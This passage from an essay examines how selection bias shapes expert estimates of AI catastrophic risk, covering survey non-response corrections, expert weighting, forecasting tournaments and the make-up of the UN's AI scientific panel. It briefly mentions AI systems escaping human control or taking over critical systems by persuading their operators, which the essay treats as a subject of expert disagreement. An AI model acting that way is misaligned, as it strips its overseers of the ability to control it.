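The second condition often fails. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, examined a survey of 60,000 Americans around the 2024 election. The organisers drew up a representative set of adults and matched each to the most similar available respondent, using traits such as gender and race. Before further weighting, the survey's estimates of Trump's vote share in each state were typically off by about 13 percentage points. The state samples ranged from 85 people to 4,222, but each was only as informative as a random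 sample of 12 to 22 people. Trump's supporters were less likely to answer than other people with the same traits.

Chooi then used the same survey's 2016 bias to correct the 2024 figures, which cut the typical error to 5 points. This worked because the bias was similar in both years and the 2016 election results showed how people had voted. Nobody has a comparable record of what all AI researchers think. A survey that nearly every researcher answered could provide one, and pollsters could use it to correct the bias in later surveys, at least for a few years.

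Organisers can weight AI researchers by gender, country, employer or citations, but in Grace's survey those traits had little effect on the answers. Weighting by what people thought about AI risk before they entered the field would be better, but no register records that. Weighting by a stand-in, such as attendance at effective altruism events, could make the estimate less accurate if attendees also know more about the subject, because it would reduce the influence of their knowledge along with their bias.

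### Modelling who stays out

Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, treated selection as a missing variable. He applied the idea to women's labour supply, where researchers observe wages only for women who have jobs. The analyst first models who gets into the sample, then uses that model to estimate how strongly selection acted on each kind of person, and adds this estimate to the equation for the outcome.

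For estimates on the log-odds scale that follow a normal curve, the simplest version is

$$\text{average among those who take part} = \mu + r\sigma\lambda,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation for the whole population, and $r$ is the correlation between people's willingness to take part and their estimate. The term $\lambda$ depends only on the share who take part, and it grows as that share falls. (The sharp entry threshold used earlier for safety researchers is the case where $r$ is 1.)

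With a response rate of 15%, $\lambda$ is about 1.55. If $\sigma$ is 1 and the typical respondent says 5%, the typical member of the population would say about 3.2% if the correlation $r$ is 0.3, and 7.7% if it is −0.3. The size and direction of the correction therefore depend on $r$, which can't be estimated from the respondents' answers alone.

To estimate $r$ credibly, the analyst needs a variable that affects who takes part but has no other effect on their answers. *Is the Magic Still There*, a review of how criminologists use the method, says they have often misapplied it and stresses the importance of such a variable. Without one, the correction term can be predicted almost exactly from the other variables in the equation, which makes the results unstable. Puhani (2000), in *The Heckman Correction for Sample Selection and Its Critique*, strongly recommends checking for this problem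 before choosing an estimator.

A suitable variable for entry into AI safety is hard to think of. Living near an active campus group makes a student more likely to join the field, but it also leads the student to spend more time with people who are worried about AI. Even a lottery for places on an introductory course would change what the winners believe as well as where they work.

Selection is easier to correct for in surveys, because organisers can randomly vary the payment they offer. Suppose a small payment gets 10% of researchers to answer, with a mean estimate of 9%, and a large one gets 20%, with a mean of 7%. If everyone who would answer for the small payment would also answer for the large one, the extra respondents must average 5%. That would be good evidence that the small-payment sample was too worried to be representative, but much weaker evidence about the 80% who still didn't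 answer. Extending the trend in a straight line until everyone answered would give a mean of minus 9%, which is impossible, so the analyst has to assume some other shape. Heckman's method usually assumes a normal curve, and little of the data could be used to check that assumption.

### Assuming the worst about everyone who is missing

Another approach makes no assumption about the missing people and reports the full range of results their answers could have produced. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, applied it to a New York Times/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024. Of the people who named one of the two main candidates, 54.4% chose Trump, and the usual formula gives a margin of error of 2.5 points. But only about 1.4% of the voters the pollsters tried to reach had responded. Assuming nothing about the others, Dominitz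 and Manski estimated Trump's share at 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points.

Assumptions narrow the range. If Trump's support among the people who didn't respond was between 30% and 70%, the margin of error falls to 19.7 points. If it was between 0 and 10 points lower than among respondents, the estimate becomes 49.5%, plus or minus 5.1. This method lets readers see which assumption added the precision and reject it if they disagree.

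Grace's survey had a 15% response rate, so the share of all invited researchers who would give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance could be anywhere from 9% to 94%. If that share differed by no more than 20 points between respondents and nonrespondents, the range would be 41% to 75%. The lower end of the first range is still useful because it means that around 1,600 published AI researchers held this view, regardless of what nonrespondents thought.

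The method barely constrains the mean estimate of the chance of catastrophe. The respondents' mean was 9%, so the mean for everyone invited lies between about 1% and 86%. These bounds apply to researchers' beliefs, and those beliefs could all be wrong.

### Weighting experts by their test scores

An analyst can test how well each expert in a group makes estimates, instead of asking whether the group is representative. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk analysis, developed the best-known method. Experts first answer test questions about quantities that the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, they give a range that should have a 90% chance of containing the true value, and a middle value that the true value is equally likely to be above or below.

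The analyst then checks whether the true answers fell inside each expert's ranges as often as they should have. On 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert's ranges would miss about twice. Suppose another expert's ranges miss ten times, five on each side. A well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly only about once in 7,000 tries, and that probability becomes the second expert's calibration score. Cooke multiplies this score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are to get the expert's weight. Experts with very poor calibration can get zero weight.

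Weighting experts by their performance on test questions is an attractive way to deal with selection, since worried and unworried experts face the same test. It works best when the test questions resemble the real one. A volcanologist who is good at estimating the size of past eruptions is probably better than average at estimating the size of the next. For AI catastrophe, the available test questions are about benchmark scores, company revenues or laws in the next few years. Someone could be excellent at those without being any better at judging whether people would keep control of much more capable systems.

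Long periods without a catastrophe don't help much either. Suppose the true chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 1 in 10,000. After ten years, there will most likely have been no catastrophe, and that record would slightly favour the second forecaster, by a factor of 1.1, even though their estimate was 100 times too low.

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, people's accuracy on short-run questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-run risk. If that holds in general, weighting by accuracy will barely change the combined estimate, because accurate forecasters give high and low estimates about as often as inaccurate ones do.

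The choice of questions used to weight forecasters can also reintroduce selection effects. The tournament's experts and superforecasters scored about equally on the experts' own subjects, which would justify equal weights. But judging them only on the four AI benchmarks would favour the experts by about 40 to 1, if the benchmarks are treated as independent questions and each group is assumed to have given every actual result its average probability (24.6% for experts, 9.7% for superforecasters). The experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 3%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Equal weights give a combined estimate of 1.7%, while weights of 40 to 1 give 2.9%. However, all four questions were about how fast AI would improve, so a group that expected fast progress for bad reasons would have scored just as well.

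### Reporting the pools separately

An organiser can also publish the pools' estimates separately, as 25%, 5% and 0.4%, with a note on how people came to be in each pool. This needs no model, and it prevents a change in recruitment from looking like a change in the risk. It also lets readers see when the disagreement matters. All three estimates would justify a precaution that is worth taking whenever the risk is above 0.1%, but only the 25% estimate would justify one that is worth taking only above 10%.

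Reporting a separate estimate for each pool of experts doesn't remove selection within the pools, and someone still has to decide which pools to include. A government with one budget will also end up weighting the estimates somehow, perhaps by favoring the group whose views it already liked.

### Discounting the worried experts

Safety researchers plausibly chose their field because they were worried. But it doesn't follow that their estimates are too high and should be marked down unless one knows how selection has affected the other estimates. Many people skip that step and apply this simpler correction in their heads.

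Suppose safety researchers put the risk at 25% and AI builders put it at 1%. The geometric mean of their odds gives 5.5%. These figures could come from a population of informed people who would typically say 5%, if the more worried ones went into safety and the less worried ones went into industry. In that case 5.5% is about right. Lowering the safety researchers' estimate to 5%, while leaving the builders' estimate alone, would reduce the combined estimate to 2.3%, less than half of what it should be.

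Other kinds of selection could have produced the same two estimates. If the builders are typical of informed people and only the safety researchers are unusual, the combined estimate should fall to 1%. If only the builders are unusual, it should rise to 25%. Nobody can tell from the estimates alone which of these happened, so even the direction of the correction is unknown.

The two biases may not cancel. They did in the first case because they were nearly equal in size and the two groups had equal weight. With ten builders for every safety researcher, the same calculation would give 1.4%. Builders' bias about catastrophe also may not be opposite to safety researchers' bias, since several of the most prominent builders have put the risk at 10% or more.

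People who belong to neither group or decline to join panels make the problem worse, because nobody knows how many there are or how extreme their estimates would be.

If selection fully explains why safety researchers agree, their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a reader should return to the estimate they had before hearing of it, but not go lower. A reader who put the risk at 8% before hearing of the agreement, and who drops to 2% after learning that safety researchers are self-selected, has treated the researchers' worry as evidence of safety.

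A more careful discount would allow for the chance that the safety researchers know something. Suppose a reader would accept 25% if the researchers' worry came from knowledge, and 5% if it came entirely from selection. If the reader thinks these explanations are equally likely, their own estimate should be 15%. If they think the knowledge explanation has only a one-in-five chance of being right, their estimate should be 9%, nearly twice the 5% they would get by ignoring the safety researchers.

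## Whether a neutral pool of experts exists

Correcting for selection would be much easier if researchers could find a neutral pool of experts, a group of people who know about AI risk but whose membership in the group did not depend on what they believed about it. Researchers could ask that group for its estimate, or use its answers to measure the bias in everyone else's.

A neutral pool of experts on AI catastrophic risk arguably cannot exist. Judging the risk takes long study, and few people study it for long unless they care about the answer. Those who study it for long also acquire colleagues, funding and a reputation, which may change what they think. On this argument, selection or influence has affected everyone who knows enough to judge the risk.

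That is a fair description of how people now become experts on AI risk, but it leaves open whether someone could become informed in another way.

### Study, motives and colleagues

How much study someone needs depends on what they have to know. *Experts* (Goldman 2001), a philosophy paper on how laypeople can choose between rival specialists, distinguishes two kinds of questions in a subject. Primary questions are the ones its researchers want to answer. Secondary questions are about what evidence and arguments exist and what prominent researchers make of them. Someone who can answer only the secondary questions is an expert in a weak sense.

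People can apparently become weak experts on AI catastrophe in a few weeks. In the adversarial collaboration, about 80 hours was enough for a typical sceptic to learn the other side's case. Nobody has shown that a further 5,000 hours makes a person's estimate of the risk more accurate. The extra time may sometimes help, since someone who has trained large models might notice that an argument rests on a false assumption about them. That is a reason to consult such people, but it doesn't justify letting only them judge.

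Caring about the answer does not disqualify anyone either. Almost everyone cares whether AI will kill them, just as jurors care whether a murderer goes free. A pool loses its neutrality when people's beliefs about the answer affect whether they take up the question. This happens easily with volunteers, but paying people to take part can weaken the link. In the earlier questionnaire example, the worried fifth of researchers supplied 43% of the answers because they were three times as likely to take part. If generous pay raised participation to 90% among the worried and 80% among the others, that share would fall to 22%.

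Colleagues and incentives affect people who make a career of AI risk much more than people who study it for two months and then go back to their jobs. The reading list is a bigger problem for these short-term participants. If Sempere is right that advocates have developed their arguments much further than critics have, the views of a group that reads the existing literature will reflect that imbalance, however fairly the organisers chose its members.

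A pool of experts doesn't stop being neutral when its members make up their minds, just as a jury's verdict doesn't show that the jury was biased. The pool's neutrality depends on how people entered it and what they encountered there.

### The candidates

Of the existing groups, superforecasters are selected in the most promising way. They qualified by accurately forecasting elections, wars and economies, so their opinions about AI played no direct part in their selection. Few of them depend on AI companies or safety funders for a living. But they know less about AI than the specialists do, and they underestimated its progress on several benchmarks.

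Superforecasters may still have been selected partly for how they think. A person who expects next year to look like this year will usually score well on questions about next year, and the same habit may produce low estimates of an unprecedented disaster. Short-run accuracy did not correlate with long-run estimates in the 2022 tournament, which is some evidence against this. Superforecasters who think the risks are negligible may also decline to spend months on them, as a few did in 2022. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, suspect that forecasters in general lean towards worry, because the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism and people alarmed about AI have more reason to take up forecasting. This is probably truer of hobby forecasters than of the tournament's superforecasters,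 only 9% of whom had been to an effective altruism meetup.

Machine-learning researchers who have never taken a public position look neutral because neither camp can claim them. They understand the systems, though Field's survey suggests that many don't know the arguments. They also chose their careers partly because they thought AI would be important. In *AI Timelines*, Holden Karnofsky compared relying on them alone for forecasts to relying on solar energy or oil companies to forecast climate change. He wrote that people who build a technology have part of the picture, but that forecasting its effects is a different activity.

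Requiring experts to have no stated view on AI catastrophic risk makes the pool worse, because it removes everyone who studied the arguments, found one side convincing and said so. Those left include some careful agnostics, but also people who never thought about the subject or thought it too silly to discuss.

Economists and other outside scholars mostly chose their fields for reasons unrelated to AI. One way to use them is to divide the problem into parts and have specialists review each one. When Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wrote about AI timelines in 2021, the organisation had already asked outside reviewers to criticise the technical reports behind his forecasts. Economists reviewed a report on explosive growth, machine-learning researchers reviewed one on how much computing power advanced AI might need, and specialists in probability reviewed one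 on how to forecast from very little information. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, an outside critique, judged that credible experts had reviewed all but two of the reports.

Each reviewer could judge a question from their own discipline without a settled opinion about AI. But the organisation that commissioned the reports also arranged the reviews, and somebody still had to combine the parts. The reports were also mainly about when powerful AI might arrive. Much of the disagreement about catastrophe is over whether a very capable AI system would try to escape human control, which no established outside discipline studies.

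Specialists in nuclear or industrial risk know how safeguards fail and how organisations ignore warnings, and most have no stake in AI. But their numerical methods don't transfer well. An engineer can estimate the chance of a reactor accident partly from the many recorded failures of pumps and valves, but there is no such record for the steps leading to an AI catastrophe. The kind of person who enters these fields may also bias the estimates. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that in the 2022 tournament people's beliefs about different risks were correlated, perhaps because some people think the world is fragile in general. If such people are more likely to study nuclear war, they will tend to give high estimates for AI too, even if they had never thought about AI when they chose their careers.

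The remaining option is to choose people by lottery and pay them to study the question. This pool would have the least selection bias, provided most of those invited accept and stay to the end. The lottery could draw from scholars or from citizens. Scholars would learn faster and be more used to weighing technical claims, while citizens would have a better claim to speak for the public. Neither group's exact percentages would deserve much trust, because even after several weeks of reading about AI, people's answers might still depend on the format of the question.

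Such a group would be affordable. Paying 200 scholars $100 an hour for 80 hours each would cost $1.6 million, plus staff costs. With 200 members drawn at random, the share holding a given view would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Organisers could check how much the reading list influenced members by giving them different readings and comparing their answers.

No existing group is therefore fully neutral, but an institution with some money could build one that comes close.

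### Choosing between experts without a track record

Until somebody finds a neutral pool of experts, a reader has to choose among experts who have all passed through some filter. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence a layperson could use: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree, what others say about their competence (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

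He thought track records might be the best of these. Few people today can say whether Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on that day will know. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something others don't, and a layperson can see this without learning astronomy. Predictions about AI catastrophe don't become checkable this way.

A forecaster's long record on other questions would not help much in judging how well they estimate small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagined a forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event, and another who is equally good except that they never go below 1%. Each forecasts a separate set of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With the Brier score, which penalises the squared distance between forecast and outcome, it would take on the order of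 a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score better. If both answered the same questions, it would take around 100,000, which is still impractical. The second forecaster could therefore put a one-in-a-million risk at 1% without their record revealing the error.

The remaining four tests vary in usefulness.

Checking experts' interests works best when there is no track record, because funding and employment are often public. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. In AI, this test counts against builders who own shares in their companies and, less strongly, against safety researchers whose jobs depend on concern about the risk, so both sides usually have interests that could bias them. Goldman also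 warned that outsiders find it much harder to see a bias shared by a whole field, for example when its members exaggerate their evidence to attract funding, or when people with a certain viewpoint are missing.

A layperson usually can't check the premises of a technical argument, but can watch how a debate goes. Goldman thinks that if one expert answers every objection and the other keeps failing to, this is some evidence, though not conclusive, that the first has greater expertise. He admits that a polished debater can give the same impression. In AI risk, this test favours whoever has had more practice debating. It would also have been hard to apply to the adversarial collaboration, where neither side gave way.

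A doctorate in machine learning shows that other specialists think the holder knows the field, and that knowledge is useful for judging claims about how AI systems work. No qualification certifies that someone can estimate the chance of catastrophe. Fellowships in AI safety come closest, but most of the people who award them are worried about the risk themselves.

Agreement among experts adds no support to a claim if they would have agreed just as readily had it been false. Goldman, for example, wrote that creationists would not become more credible to him by outnumbering evolutionary scientists. Counting experts is therefore of little use for AI risk.

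A cautious reader would therefore look first at experts' interests, use credentials for the technical parts of the question, and consider debates in which both sides had time to prepare. That would let the reader dismiss some bad experts, but not choose between estimates of 20% and 0.12%.

### Perhaps nobody is an expert

Goldman's tests are for finding the better of two experts, but there may be no experts on AI catastrophic risk. Karnofsky took the same view of a closely related question, when AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future" would arrive. He put the chance of its arrival at more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060. The question draws on computer science, neuroscience, economic history and the philosophy of probability, and no job or credential covers all of them. He also wasn't sure that it suited an academic field, because it seemed more like predicting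 an election than like political science.

Karnofsky nevertheless thought people should act on the best arguments available, for three reasons. There may not be time to wait for a mature field of experts to form and agree. If a good rebuttal exists, people are more likely to produce it once the claim is well known and influential. And someone who ignores every claim that lacks an expert consensus will never be early to notice anything important. He agreed with sceptics that the discussion was small, homogeneous and insular, and he accepted some risk of self-delusion in order to act in time.

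The second of these reasons can now be roughly tested, because the claim has since become famous. Karnofsky hoped that publicity would either expose a fatal flaw in the claim or convince people that there was none. Critics have appeared, but neither has happened yet, because the people who know the subject best still disagree about catastrophe.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that nobody has special knowledge of the risk, and they conclude that governments should not base policy on anyone's probability. They say such a number can be justified by similar past events, a well-supported theory, or a forecaster's judgment. For asteroids, scientists can combine past events with theory. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and they can use physics to estimate roughly how much damage each size would do. For AI catastrophe, there is neither a good set of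 past cases nor a well-supported theory, so forecasters have to rely on judgment.

In the written explanations from the 2022 tournament, Narayanan and Kapoor found speculation that anybody might come up with, such as that AI might take over critical systems by persuading the people who run them, or might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. They did not object to such speculation, but thought it gave the forecasters' hunches no more authority than anyone else's.

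They also argue, on political grounds, that when a government burdens people who may reject its reasons, for example by restricting the release of open AI models, it owes them an explanation based on more than a forecaster's hunch.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Karnofsky less than it first appears. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, and Karnofsky was partly explaining the thinking behind a philanthropic funder's grants. A funder that acts on a contested judgment risks its own money, whereas a government makes other people bear the consequences.

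The usual reply is that governments have to estimate the risk even if they never state their estimate. Katja Grace argues in AI Impacts' FAQ that deciding whether to rush a technology or regulate it carefully means guessing how large its benefits and harms will be. Karger said much the same about hearings in the US Congress, where speakers assume that the risk is large enough to discuss but seldom say how large they think it is. He compared published forecasts of existential risk to surveys of inflation expectations, which economists have run since the 1960s and which give everyone a common starting point.

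Suppose a safety rule would cost 0.01% as much as the damage from a catastrophe and would reduce the risk of that catastrophe by a tenth. The rule is worth adopting if the risk is above 0.1%. A minister who accepts those figures but rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the risk were below 0.1%, even if the minister has never written down a probability.

I think this reply rebuts the idea that governments can stay out of the matter. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can say it is low enough to ignore, so doing nothing has to be justified too. The reply gives less support to the estimates themselves. Grace argues that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unacknowledged guesses of whoever happens to be in charge, but this won't hold if the well-informed people share a large bias. Karger concedes part of the point about explanation, saying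 that a policymaker would find it very hard to rely on a "black box number" from a group recruited online, and much easier to rely on analysts who could describe the mechanisms behind their view.

### The UN's panel of forty

Governments have tried to get such explanations from official expert bodies. The broadest is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which publishes a yearly summary of existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. The UN General Assembly set the panel's rules in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. Candidates must disclose financial, professional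 and personal interests when nominated, and members must keep doing so.

Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that there were more than 2,600 candidates, and three UN bodies reviewed them. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. According to the UN's account of the meeting, the United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach", and the Inquirer reported a further complaint about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen it. Ukraine objected to the Russian nominee, who it said helped manage a leading state-owned bank.

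The selection criteria cover expertise, discipline, geography, gender and countries' levels of technological development, but not opinions about AI risk. This meets one requirement of a neutral pool, since nobody had to hold a particular view to qualify. But the candidates had put themselves forward or been put forward by supporters, and the reviewers could favour whichever candidates they preferred.

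The limit on nationality also balances members' nationalities better than their workplaces. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page lists two Americans, but at least eleven members hold posts at American companies or universities. Oweke pointed out in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that four of the forty members have their main jobs at large American technology firms. The page shows members at Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. Only two of the forty biographies mention AI safety or alignment, although one of the two co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also runs LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI. The other co-chair is Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

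Negotiators argued more about the panel's independence from governments than about its independence from companies. Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, writes that the bloc wanted governments to have some administrative link to the panel and a larger role in nominating experts, and that richer countries strongly opposed any such channel. The two sides could not agree, so they passed a vague resolution and left the panel to write its own procedures. By contrast, member governments set the rules for the UN's climate panel and approve its summary for policymakers line by line.

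The new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first findings in July 2026. The central warning of its *Preliminary Report* was that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Bengio added, in a statement the UN released, that science could not currently guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm.

Critics soon asked how the panel had reached its conclusions. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) noted that the panel named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions, and published no declarations of members' interests. The panel was supposed to document disagreement as well as consensus, but the only sign of disagreement they found was a remark that "no member endorses every point". They also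 thought catastrophic risk and the most advanced AI systems got more attention than the everyday harms of existing systems, and that this matched the research interests of some of the most prominent members. They complained that readers couldn't tell whether the emphasis came from the evidence or from who was on the panel, though they didn't doubt those members' integrity.

Other scientific bodies have stricter or clearer rules on conflicts of interest. According to Tucker and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency puts members' declarations in a searchable public database, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports, and the climate panel keeps declarations confidential but has a standing committee review them. In September the journalist Nafeez Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*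 that the AI panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assesses.

Trying to sound neutral can cause a dispute. Salvaggio (2026) argued in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the panel had adopted a definition of AI that leaves out the people who develop and train it. He thought this was a political choice because governments that use the definition may overlook those people when assigning responsibility.

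### Two other official bodies

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which began after a 2023 summit on AI safety in Britain. About 100 experts contributed to its first full edition, in January 2025. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated someone to an advisory panel that commented on drafts, but the writers decided the final content. They reported that some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. This is more informative than a consensus statement, but it leaves out how many experts hold each view and how they came to be experts.

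The EU's scientific panel has the narrower job of advising the European Commission on enforcing the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, and can alert officials to large-scale risks from general-purpose AI models. The Commission chooses the members, who must have up-to-date scientific or technical expertise, publish declarations of interest, and be independent of any company that provides AI systems. The independence rule would exclude the four UN panel members who work for large technology firms.

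Barring employees of AI companies removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but also many of the people who know most about the newest systems. The rule is also one-sided, since a researcher whose salary comes from a foundation worried about AI catastrophe can join if they declare it.

### Balanced panels and neutral members

None of the three bodies chooses members by their opinions about catastrophe. An organiser could appoint equal numbers of worried and unworried people, as the Forecasting Research Institute did for its adversarial collaboration, but the panel would then be balanced without having any neutral members.

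Whether a panel is balanced depends on how the organiser counts the camps. Recognising a third camp can change the panel's average even though nobody has learned anything about AI. Camps also should not automatically get equal numbers of seats, because that would be a poor way to settle the question if one side had almost all the evidence, and nobody can tell in advance whether one side does.

Balanced panels are better at producing arguments than estimates. People who disagree have a reason to look for each other's mistakes, and an organiser can pay the side with fewer full-time advocates to develop its case. Courts work similarly, in that committed advocates present the evidence and a jury, chosen partly by lot, decides. For AI risk, each camp could prepare its best case and answer questions, and then scholars drawn at random and paid for their time could give their estimates. The scholars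 might still be wrong, but the organisers would have a list of everyone they had invited and could check who had refused.
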